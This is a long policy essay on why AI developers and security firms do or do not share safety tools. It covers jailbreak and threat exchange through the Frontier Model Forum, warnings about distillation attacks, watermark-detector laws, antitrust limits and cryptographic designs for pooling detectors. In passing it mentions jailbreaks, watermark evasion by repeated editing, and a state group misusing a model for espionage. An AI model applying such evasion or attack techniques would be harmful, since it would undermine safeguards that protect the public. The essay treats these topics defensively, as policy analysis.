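Gold Eagle, a new federal programme set up under an executive order of June 2026, may show how much liability matters. It is a clearinghouse for software flaws, including the growing number that AI systems find, and it depends on companies volunteering new flaws, observations of how models behave and other proprietary details. FDD (2026) warned in July that companies would hesitate to share these if doing so exposed them to lawsuits, antitrust cases or reputational damage. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*,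 a briefing from the law firm Wiley, likewise advises companies to consider how liability and confidentiality will work before they join. The Internet Governance Project opposes a central clearinghouse because it expects one to repeat the failures of AIS. It prefers AI developers to give defenders direct access to their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos in Project Glasswing.

AI developers might readily share signs of distillation attacks if the law clearly covered such sharing. In these attacks, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. CNAS wants an updated Act to protect companies that exchange signs of them, such as unusual patterns of queries, and Daniel told Roll Call that the law would "absolutely" benefit from covering them. Developers have a strong commercial reason to cooperate. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about an account that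 is copying models, both are better protected against the same outside competitor. They don't have this shared interest in exchanging a detector that helps one of them build a better model than the other.

### What public money can and can't buy

Governments can pay for services that everyone needs but nobody wants to fund alone. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. When a software company, a scanning tool and a news report all use that number, a customer can be sure they refer to the same flaw.

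A shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities is useful only if everyone uses the same one, so no company gains a lead from it and V is close to zero. The difficulty is free riding. The US government solved this by paying MITRE, a nonprofit, to run the catalogue, but that made a service used around the world dependent on one contract. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day, and at the last moment CISA extended it for 11 months. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls the episode a "contracting fiasco" and reports on a proposal to write CISA's role into law.

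Cuts can also weaken a service without ending it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another federal agency, used to add context to flaws in the catalogue but now does so for only some of them. CISA also issues fewer alerts than before. Daniel attributes both changes, which Roll Call reported in October 2026, to reduced "staffing and dollars". A company that relied on the free context must now do the work itself or buy it from a vendor.

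The Multi-State ISAC serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, and for years federal money let them belong for free. That funding ended entirely on 30 September 2025, and the nonprofit that runs the ISAC, the Center for Internet Security, began to charge for membership. The members don't compete with one another, so they have little reason to withhold information. But a small town with no security staff may decide it can't afford the fee, although it probably needs the warnings more than a large state does.

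Both cases concern common services, which are the easiest things for a government to fund. Public money could in principle also buy access to a private safety tool, though neither CVE nor the Multi-State ISAC has tested this. In the earlier example, the developer would share its detector for any payment above 25, but the six companies might never raise the money. A government could pay instead, on behalf of everyone the tool protects. It would have to estimate what the tool was worth, and the owner would have an incentive to exaggerate.

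### A duty to report is not a duty to share tools

A government that mandates sharing does not need to make it worthwhile. The United States and the European Union have both chosen to require reports of cyber incidents, with short deadlines.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Serious incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments |
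| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later |

The American law has not yet produced any compulsory reports. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing the detailed rule, which has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The EU's NIS2 duties depend on each member state's legislation. The Cyber Resilience Act sets 11 September 2026 as the start of its reporting duties, which is too recent for anyone to judge their effect.

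Of the reasons companies withhold information, a duty to report best addresses the fear of embarrassment. A company that volunteers a report of a break-in looks worse than a competitor that stays silent, but the competitor loses that advantage when both must report. The duty also covers companies that would never join a voluntary sharing group. But a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and one that expects its reports to cause it trouble may put less effort into detecting break-ins.

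These laws require companies to tell an authority what happened, but not to give their competitors the means of detecting it. For example, CNAS recounts Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic had found the campaign through its own monitoring. A reporting duty could have obliged it to describe the attack and hand over the addresses and accounts involved. Anthropic would still have kept its monitoring system, and another developer with weaker monitoring would probably still have missed the next campaign on its own service.

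The other developer will learn from the report only if the authority that receives it removes confidential details, decides who needs the information and passes it on while it is still useful. CISA struggled with the last two tasks in its Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program, and receiving more reports would not have helped it sort them.

A duty to share the tools themselves would address V directly by forcing owners to give up their advantage. Olson's objection would also be strongest here, because a company that must hand a costly monitoring system to its rivals has less reason to build a good one. The government could preserve some of that incentive by paying compensation, or by requiring the owner only to run the tool for others and report the result. None of the reporting laws in the table requires even this limited form of sharing.

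An order to share can also fail when nobody provides the resources to carry it out. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House told recipient federal departments and agencies to take an active part in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and to set aside the necessary resources. By 2024 only 18 federal bodies were participating. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, CISA officials said the barriers included a lack of dedicated funding and the agencies' failure to follow the government's own recommendations on sharing.

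## Which arrangements do AI developers already have?

Incident-reporting laws don't require AI developers to share safety tools, so what developers get from one another depends mostly on voluntary agreements. The most established is between members of the Frontier Model Forum. Some developers also let selected outsiders use powerful models, and new laws require some developers to offer detectors to the public.

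### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI models. The Forum sorts this information into three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, and signs of an attack |
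| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own |

The agreement lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a recipient may improve its safeguards, design tests or repair weaknesses in its own systems. It may also generate synthetic data to train a model, but only if the training addresses a known safety gap.

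These limits should reduce V, but a safer chatbot is often a better product. The agreement allows a company that receives a thousand jailbreaks to use them to make its own chatbot more reliable, and the company can then win customers from the sender. The sender would also have difficulty finding out whether a competitor had used the information for something else.

A synthetic-data detector fits the agreement poorly. AI-written text in a web crawl isn't a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, and the nine uses don't include removing it to improve a model's general quality. A method for erasing watermarks might count as a vulnerability, in which case Google could warn OpenAI about it under the agreement. But the two companies would probably need a separate contract before OpenAI could check its training data for Google's watermark.

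In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The jailbreaks are raw material, like the malware samples that antivirus companies share. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or cybersecurity that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. These datasets are the closest the members are known to have come to building a safety tool together.

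The Forum plans to develop, host and distribute a wider range of safety tools, including some too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. It could give several competitors access to a tool it hosts without making the tool available to everyone who might want to evade it. The Forum has not said which tools it has in mind or whether members would have to contribute any.

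Outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not say what they were, how many items members have exchanged or which companies supplied them. The Forum has not publicly mentioned a minimum contribution or a penalty for misusing information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper by the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead, noted that there were "very few public details" about how the sharing worked.

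Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of a jailbreak could help attackers. A yearly total would not, and the Cyber Threat Alliance publishes both its totals and its rules on contributions. The Forum may have less need for a quota because it has only six members, who would probably notice if one never sent anything.

### Warnings about copied models

The best-known exchange through the Forum concerns distillation attacks, also called adversarial distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect these attacks.

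A single developer can struggle to spot this kind of copying. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. The developer has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or a pattern of questions. A warning from another developer that has seen the pattern saves much of that work.

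OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could share these warnings easily because they all lose sales to the same outside competitors. Suppose a cheap copy would take $3 million in sales from each of them, whichever company's model it imitated. If OpenAI can prevent the copying by spending $500,000 to warn the other two, it protects $3 million of its own sales, so the warning pays for itself even if OpenAI never gets one in return. OpenAI also gives up almost no advantage, because withholding the warning would not have won it customers from Anthropic or Google.

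There is also a safety argument for preventing distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that a copied model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can misuse it. The Forum's members would also benefit commercially from less copying. A company that cared only about profit would have shared the same warnings, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether these companies would share a tool that gave one of them a lead.

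It is also unclear how far the cooperation went. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example of antitrust fears deterring useful cooperation. That account and Bloomberg's report can both be true if the companies exchanged warnings but did not agree on how to respond. Warning a competitor about a suspicious account carries less legal risk than agreeing that all three companies will refuse to serve the same customer, which a court might see as a boycott.

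### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

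Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

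李 gives the fullest account of the authority's remit in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (roughly, "Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with AI safety body, starting as early as this year"). The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The list does not include sharing safety tools, so a developer could pass every audit and still keep all its detectors to itself.

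The authority might still lead to shared tools if it ran tests itself, because it would then need a common set of tests that members could contribute or pay for together. In September, the working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the working group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

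The authority was still a plan at that stage. The group was considering candidates for chief executive but had not decided who could join, and the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal regulator supervises FINRA's work. An AI company could leave a voluntary authority and keep selling its models.

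### Vetted access to models that find security flaws

Two programmes give selected outsiders access to powerful tools without releasing them publicly. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets chosen organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved users more help with security work than its models would normally provide. Meserole describes both as ways to help trusted defenders find and fix flaws faster. Attackers could also use such models to find flaws, so the models count as safety tools only when defenders use them.

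The table summarises the terms that the companies announced when they launched the programmes.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Who gets in | Partners that Anthropic selects, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | People who verify their identity, and companies that apply for their staff |
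| Conditions | Defensive security work, with partners sharing what they learn where they can | No malware, data theft or unauthorised testing |
| Financial support | Up to $100 million in credits for using the model | $10 million in credits for defenders |

Anthropic's first partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI models. Anthropic had good reason to admit them because they also make browsers, operating systems and cloud services that its own customers rely on. In the condition S + R > V + C, their security work makes S large. V stays fairly small because a partner sends questions to the model but never receives the model itself.

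The programmes also benefit the developers commercially. Credits let large companies build a model into their daily work before they have to pay for it, and calling a model too dangerous for general release advertises its abilities. The safety reasons can still be true. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, whereas a purely commercial company would have wanted more customers for it.

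A developer's choice of partners also affects competition between those partners and their rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, and a smaller security company without access would find it harder to match them. OpenAI lets anyone apply by proving their identity, which is fairer to newcomers but means OpenAI must judge many more applicants. Neither programme requires the developer to let competitors use its own safety systems, such as the classifiers that detect misuse.

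### Laws that require detectors

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. The Act requires any company whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly visitors or users to offer the public a free tool for checking whether that system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. The tool must accept both uploaded files and web links, and other software must be able to use it. It must show any information it finds about the system that made the file, without revealing personal information about the user.

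The California law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. A second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026, when the marking rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also took effect. A company that breaks the California law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate one.

Article 50 also covers text. It requires marking methods to be effective, robust and "interoperable" as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't say that everyone must have access to a detector. Only companies that sign the code of practice must also provide a way to check watermarks.

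| | California's AI Transparency Act | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| What providers must offer | A free public detector for their own output | Marked, detectable output, plus a way to check watermarks if they have signed the code |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, originally 1 January | 2 August 2026, with older models given until 2 December |

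Neither law requires a developer to publish its detection keys or the code of its detector, so answering queries is enough.

Because of the difference in coverage, the California law gave OpenAI a legal reason to open its image checker but not its text detector. This may help explain why the public can check images more easily than text. OpenAI opened its image and audio checker to other companies' software in July 2026, just before the law was due to take effect. Text detection is also less reliable, which is a good reason to restrict the text detector.

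### Can rivals clean their data with a public checker?

A public checker could help a competitor remove synthetic images from its training data, but how much it helps depends on how quickly the competitor can submit files. Checking a billion images would take more than three years at ten checks a second, but about 12 days at a thousand a second.

California's law lets a developer restrict access to prevent "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its AI system. The law doesn't mention competitors' training data, but a developer could cite the risk of evasion to justify limiting bulk checks, which would also stop a rival from checking a billion images.

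A competitor could also learn something useful from far fewer checks. Suppose it is considering images from 1,000 websites and submits 1,000 images from each. At ten checks a second, this takes a little over a day. If the checker finds OpenAI's mark on 40% of the images from one site and 1% of those from another, the competitor can drop the first site or use less of it. With a sample of 1,000, the 40% estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Sampling is cruder than checking every file, because the competitor would still keep some synthetic images and lose some human-made ones.

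Sampling has drawbacks for the competitor. It would show OpenAI which sites the competitor was interested in, and it would cover only images that carry OpenAI's mark. The competitor would have to repeat the sampling with other developers' checkers to learn about images that carry their marks.

The largest developers don't offer the public a text detector, so rivals currently gain almost nothing from public checkers for text. The laws therefore haven't forced developers to give up much of the training-data advantage described earlier.

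### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

AI companies say they would cooperate more on safety if they knew what antitrust law allowed. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the legal risk comes from the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

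An agreement to stop developing a certain kind of model until it is safe could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat harshly. Sharing a detector or a safety test doesn't by itself reduce what anyone sells, so a court would probably weigh its benefits. Sharing could still cause legal trouble if it revealed prices or unreleased products. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared regulators, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons not to show a competitor an unreleased model.

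Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. Under that law, courts apply the rule of reason, and successful claimants receive their actual losses instead of three times as much. A $10 million loss would then cost the companies $10 million, not $30 million.
- Congress could create an exemption for AI safety information like the one that the 2015 Act gives to threat data.
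- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could restore their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research. A safe harbour is a description of conduct that the authorities will treat as legal.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

An advance review often takes months, according to Just Security, so it would suit a permanent arrangement, such as a shared detector, better than an emergency. The Justice Department and the FTC may issue new guidelines, and have asked the public which topics these should cover, including data sharing. CEI, a free-market think tank, responded by asking for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

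Two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would let AI companies share information about distillation and other security threats and coordinate their responses, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, explains that the bill's antitrust exemption would be a defence in court. A company facing a lawsuit would have to show that it had probably acted in good faith and only for security, and the government could still ask a court to stop the arrangement. Price fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal.

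That test is awkward for tools with two uses. A similar amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June protects companies only if they act "exclusively" for a permitted purpose. Warnings about fraudulent accounts would probably qualify. A shared detector that catches fakes and also improves everyone's training data might not, unless the companies agreed to use it only to catch fakes.

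Antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle to sharing tools. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 under rules their lawyers accepted. Legal certainty would matter most for tools that companies already want to share.

### Could joint safety bodies protect the largest companies?

The strongest opposition to an antitrust exemption concerns joint plans to slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. A lawsuit soon accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to get an exemption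 through Congress.

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and competes with the largest American developers, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

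For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists, whom it doesn't name, how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this as a justification for banning competitive bids.

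Sharing a safety tool raises a different problem, because the companies that share it can gain an advantage over those they leave out. In the earlier example of 1,000 web documents, two developers that pooled their detectors would each reduce the synthetic share of their data to 13%, while a third developer of the same size, using only its own detector, would be left with 22%. The two would have better training data than their competitor even if they had started the arrangement to catch fakes.

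The existing arrangements leave out many companies. According to Just Security, no startups belong to the Forum, and neither does SpaceXAI. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry that the standards authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Those developers would have little say in rules that might later apply to them. Large companies can also spread the cost of tests and audits over far more customers than a startup can.

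The Forum's plan to include other leading AI companies could reduce this problem, depending on the terms. A startup with few users would have few jailbreaks or suspicious accounts to report, so a strict contribution quota would exclude it as effectively as closed membership. But if newcomers could use everything without contributing, the large members would have less reason to share their best material.

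## How could rivals pool detectors without handing them over?

AI providers that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) must make their watermark detectors work together in some form by 2 February 2027. In a survey of detectors that appeared by summer 2026, EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognised only their own company's output, even though Google and OpenAI share a watermarking technology for images.

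Developers could pool detectors by publishing them, answering one another's queries, giving their keys to a trusted operator, or running the checks under encryption. To compare these designs, suppose developer A has a billion web pages that it might train on, each about 4 kilobytes (4 terabytes in total), and wants to know which of them developer B's model wrote.

### Publishing the detector

B puts its detection program and key online, and A downloads them and checks the page on its own computers. B never learns that A checked anything, and anyone else can run the same check. This design also needs the least computing, because a watermark test is simple arithmetic and doesn't require running a language model. If one processor can check 1,000 pages a second, 100 of them can check a billion pages in under three hours.

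Publishing B's key would also help forgers, because most watermarks use the same key for marking and detecting, as *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) explains. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a watermark with two keys, a private one for marking and a public one that can only be used for detecting. This makes forgery harder, but an evader could still keep editing a text and testing it in private until the mark disappeared. B would also give up its whole exclusivity value, V, and get nothing in return unless its rivals published their detectors too.

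### Answering rivals' queries

In the second design, A sends the page to B, whose server runs the test and returns a yes or no. B doesn't have to share its key, but it sees the page, and a billion such pages would show B what A plans to train its next model on. Under the Code, a signatory that checks uploaded content may generally use it only for detection and must delete it immediately afterwards, but A would have to trust a competitor to comply.

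A has to send every page to every owner, so checking a billion pages with five competitors takes 5 billion checks and 20 terabytes of uploads. The Code suggests two ways to reduce this burden. Developers can agree on a common method for routing queries to the right detector, or they can add a "signpost" to their output, a mark anyone can read that shows which detector to use. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents and three developers, running every detector on every document takes 3,000 checks. With signposts, it takes 300, one for each synthetic document.

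A signpost in text would also let A discard every signposted page without asking B. B would keep its key but lose most of its advantage in training data. People evading detection would try to remove the signpost, but most people who post a chatbot's text online probably wouldn't bother.

A could also use B's answers to train its own classifier, since after sending B millions of pages it would have a large set of texts labelled as B's or not B's. B could limit the number of queries, but a limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent A from cleaning a billion pages.

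The Code also restricts charging for detectors. Signatories must offer their detectors free, and only signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users. A large developer that wanted competitors to pay for bulk checks would probably have to set up a separate service.

### Giving the keys to a trusted operator

The developers could instead give their keys to an independent operator. A sends its page to the operator, which runs every member's test and replies that an AI model wrote the page, without naming the model. B learns nothing about the page. A uploads its 4 terabytes once, which takes about nine hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The operator can also notice when someone keeps submitting altered versions of the same text.

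The Code allows signatories to meet the 2027 deadline with a shared detector of this kind, provided any other signatory can join, including small companies. But the operator would see everyone's pages and hold everyone's keys, so a single break-in could ruin all the members' watermarks. The operator could avoid holding keys by forwarding each page anonymously to the keys' owners, much as VirusTotal passes files to other companies' scanners, but the owners would then see the pages.

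*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* proposes TTP-Detect, a method that looks for traces of a watermark in the text alone. A third party could use it without knowing the key or how the watermark works. But if the method proved reliable on commercial models, A could run it too and would not need B's detector or a pool.

### Computing under encryption

Secure multiparty computation uses cryptography to let several parties calculate a result without showing one another their inputs. Developer A would supply the page to be checked, developer B would supply the key for its detector, and only A would see the result. B would learn that A had run a check but not which page it had checked, and neither would have to trust an outside operator.

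This secrecy makes some kinds of abuse harder to catch. B couldn't tell that an evader was submitting 50 versions of the same essay, so it could only limit the number of checks. A also couldn't be sure that B had answered honestly. B might falsely report that good human writing was synthetic so that A would throw it away. *PVMark* (2025) partly addresses this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With such a proof, a watermark's owner can show that it ran its detector correctly while keeping the key secret. *PVMark* is designed for court disputes over the unauthorised use of a model, which involve far fewer checks than screening a training set.

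| Design | Who can read A's pages | Who has B's key | What restrains an evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published detector | Only A | Everyone | Nothing |
| Queries to B | A and B | Only B | Limits on queries, and B can spot repeated attempts |
| Trusted operator | A and the operator | B and the operator | Limits on queries, and the operator can spot repeated attempts |
| Encrypted computation | Only A | Only B | Limits on queries |

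The last three designs lower C, the cost of sharing, by keeping B's key away from rivals and evaders, but they don't lower V. If A can check all its pages, it can remove B's text just as well as if it had the key. B can protect its lead only by limiting how many checks A makes or what A does with the results. Otherwise, B needs something in return for sharing.

### The Phish-Market protocol

*The Phish Market Protocol* (Moran and Moore, 2010) describes a way for competing take-down companies to sell each other the addresses of phishing sites. It builds on Moore's idea of a club with payments but replaces the trusted operator with cryptography. A company can buy only the addresses it needs and pays only for those it doesn't already know. The protocol keeps the seller from learning which addresses it sold, because that would reveal the buyer's clients and the gaps in its coverage.

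The protocol relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The seller can't look inside, and the buyer can't change the contents later. The companies go through the first five steps for each address:

1. The buyer commits to the list of phishing sites it already knows.
2. The seller names the bank that a site imitates, without giving the address.
3. The buyer chooses to receive either the address or a secret key that will let it fake a proof. It can't have both, and the seller can't see which it chose.
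4. The buyer sends a sealed payment token, which contains a 1 if it is paying and a 0 if it isn't.
5. The buyer gives two proofs, one that the token contains a 1 and one that it already knew the address. It must fake at least one of them.
6. At the end of the month, say, the seller adds up the tokens without opening them, and the buyer reveals only the total. The seller charges for that number of addresses.

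The buyer starts each sale with one key, which can fake either proof but not both, so the buyer has to pay for a useful new address.

| The buyer's situation | Keys it has | Proof of payment | Proof of earlier knowledge | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't want the address | 2 | Fake | Fake | 0 |
| It wants the address but already knew it | 1 | Fake | Real | 0 |
| It wants the address and it is new | 1 | Real | Fake | 1 |

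The seller cannot tell the three cases apart. General methods of secure computation could have done the same job, but in 2010 they were far too slow for lists of thousands of addresses.

Moran and Moore tested the protocol on the feeds of two large take-down companies from the first two weeks of April 2009, which contained 8,582 and 17,721 addresses. A single server simulated both companies. An address took 5.1 seconds on average to reach the buyer, including 2.4 seconds of computation, and spent the rest of that time waiting behind other addresses. No address took more than 37 seconds. These delays are negligible when a phishing site might otherwise stay online for days.

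A seller could still cheat by offering worthless addresses, although a buyer that noticed could insist on a lower price or stop buying. A seller could also name the same bank for every address it offered in a month, then see from the bill whether the buyer worked for that bank. The buyer would at least notice, since it sees the bank's name each time.

Moran and Moore don't name any company that adopted the protocol. They acknowledge that they still had to convince the take-down companies that sharing was a good idea, and that many of these companies believed their own feed was the best. The protocol dealt with free riding, the secrecy of client lists and delay, which suggests that these were not the only obstacles. A company that is sure it has the best feed expects to buy little, and it may care more about keeping its lead than about earning fees.

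### What would change for detectors

A take-down company sells addresses that it has already found, but the owner of a detector can only offer to run a test on the buyer's documents. The owner and the buyer would therefore have to run the whole test under encryption, which takes much more computation than passing on an address.

Scale is also a problem. At 2.4 seconds each, a billion checks would take Moran and Moore's server about 75 years. Modern hardware is faster and developers own a lot of it, but the test itself would be slower. It would be more realistic to check a sample from each website, as a rival might do with a public image checker. At the same speed, 100 such servers could run a million checks in about seven hours.

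A would also find it harder than a take-down company does to judge what it was buying. A take-down company can visit an address and see a fake bank site, but A couldn't tell by reading a page whether B's verdict was right. To test B, A could mix in human-written pages from an archive made before 2022. If B flagged many of them, either its detector would be faulty or B would be dishonest.

Paying only for what is new would also work well here. A would first run its own detectors and commit to the list of pages they flagged, then pay B only for synthetic pages not on the list.

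### Why the largest developer gains least

Developers differ greatly in how much of the web's synthetic text their models wrote. The earlier example of 1,000 documents, 300 of them synthetic, can reflect this if the three developers have the same 99% detectors but differ in size.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the synthetic text its model wrote | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Synthetic documents left after its own detector | 122 | 211 | 270 |
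| Synthetic share of its data | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| Synthetic share if all three pool | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The large developer's own detector removes 178 documents, leaving 822, of which 122 (about 15%) are synthetic. Pooling would cut its synthetic share by about 14 percentage points and the small developer's by about 27. The large developer would also lose its lead over both competitors. If it stayed out, the other two could still pool their detectors, but 21% of their remaining documents would be synthetic. The large developer's participation therefore matters most to the pool, although it has the least to gain.

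A minimum contribution requirement, like the Cyber Threat Alliance's daily points, would not solve this. If each member only has to supply a working detector, the large developer gets no credit for supplying the most useful one. If members earn points for each document their detector finds, the small developer may never earn enough to stay a member.

A finder's fee would work better. Suppose all three developers have collected the same billion documents, in the same proportions as above, and each pays one cent for every document another member's detector finds for it. The large developer's detector finds 356 million documents for the other two, and theirs find 119 million for it. The large developer nets $2.1 million from the small one and $0.3 million from the medium one, or $2.4 million in total. If it values its lead at more than that, the fee has to rise, and the small developer may no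 longer be able to afford it.

Such a fee would reward the company that had put the most synthetic text on the web and give every member a reason to add more, much as Moore's club might have tempted its members to create phishing sites. Members could avoid this incentive by paying the large developer a fixed sum each year, based on its past share of the text.

A good public classifier would make the bargain easier to reach but less valuable. Suppose everyone also uses the public classifier from the earlier example, and its mistakes are again unrelated to the watermark detectors'. The large developer is then left with about 2% synthetic text and the small one with about 4%. The large developer has a much smaller lead to protect, and its competitors have less reason to pay.

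### How far does the comparison with threat data hold?

A phishing address is useful only until the site disappears, often within days. One reader of Moore's proposal on Light Blue Touchpaper suggested that companies share their feeds after a delay, the way some providers give away old financial news. Moore replied that a delay would undermine the value for everyone, although a commenter from PhishLabs thought it could work. A delay makes more sense for watermarks, because marked text stays on the web for years. A developer could change its key every year and let competitors check text marked with the old keys after two years. It would keep its advantage in detecting recent text, and competitors could still remove marked text from most of what they had collected.

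The long life of a detection key also makes cheating more tempting. A member expelled for misusing a shared feed of phishing addresses loses the next day's addresses, which matter most, but one expelled after obtaining a key can keep using it for as long as the text survives. Developers can therefore rely on the threat of expulsion only if they answer queries instead of sharing keys, since members will then need new checks each time they collect new data.

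AI has few leading developers, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate and enforce. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the Code's section for providers, Search Engine Journal reports. Six companies need at most 15 pairwise agreements, and the others would soon notice a member that contributed nothing. But one refusal can also leave a large gap, as it would in the example above, whereas an ISAC with thousands of members loses little if one bank stays away. Secrets are also harder to keep in a small group. Even a developer that sees only the total number of matches learns how much of a competitor's data came from its own models.

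In practice, detection rates will often be below 99%. At the 80% that OpenAI reported for short passages, pooling would leave 60 of the 300 synthetic documents, which would make up 8% of the data. Rijo notes that detection was substantially worse for mathematics, so pooled watermark detectors would help least with some of the technical text that developers want for training.

Open models are a bigger obstacle. A security company can find a malicious site without the criminals' help, but a watermark is there only if the model's developer or user adds it. If unmarked open models had written 100 of the 300 synthetic documents, the pool would miss all of them, and its members' data would still be about 13% synthetic. Christ, Gunn and colleagues have designed a watermark for open models that is built into the model's parameters, and they proved that, under certain assumptions, it can't be removed.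 It could help with future models whose developers adopt it, but not with copies people have already downloaded.

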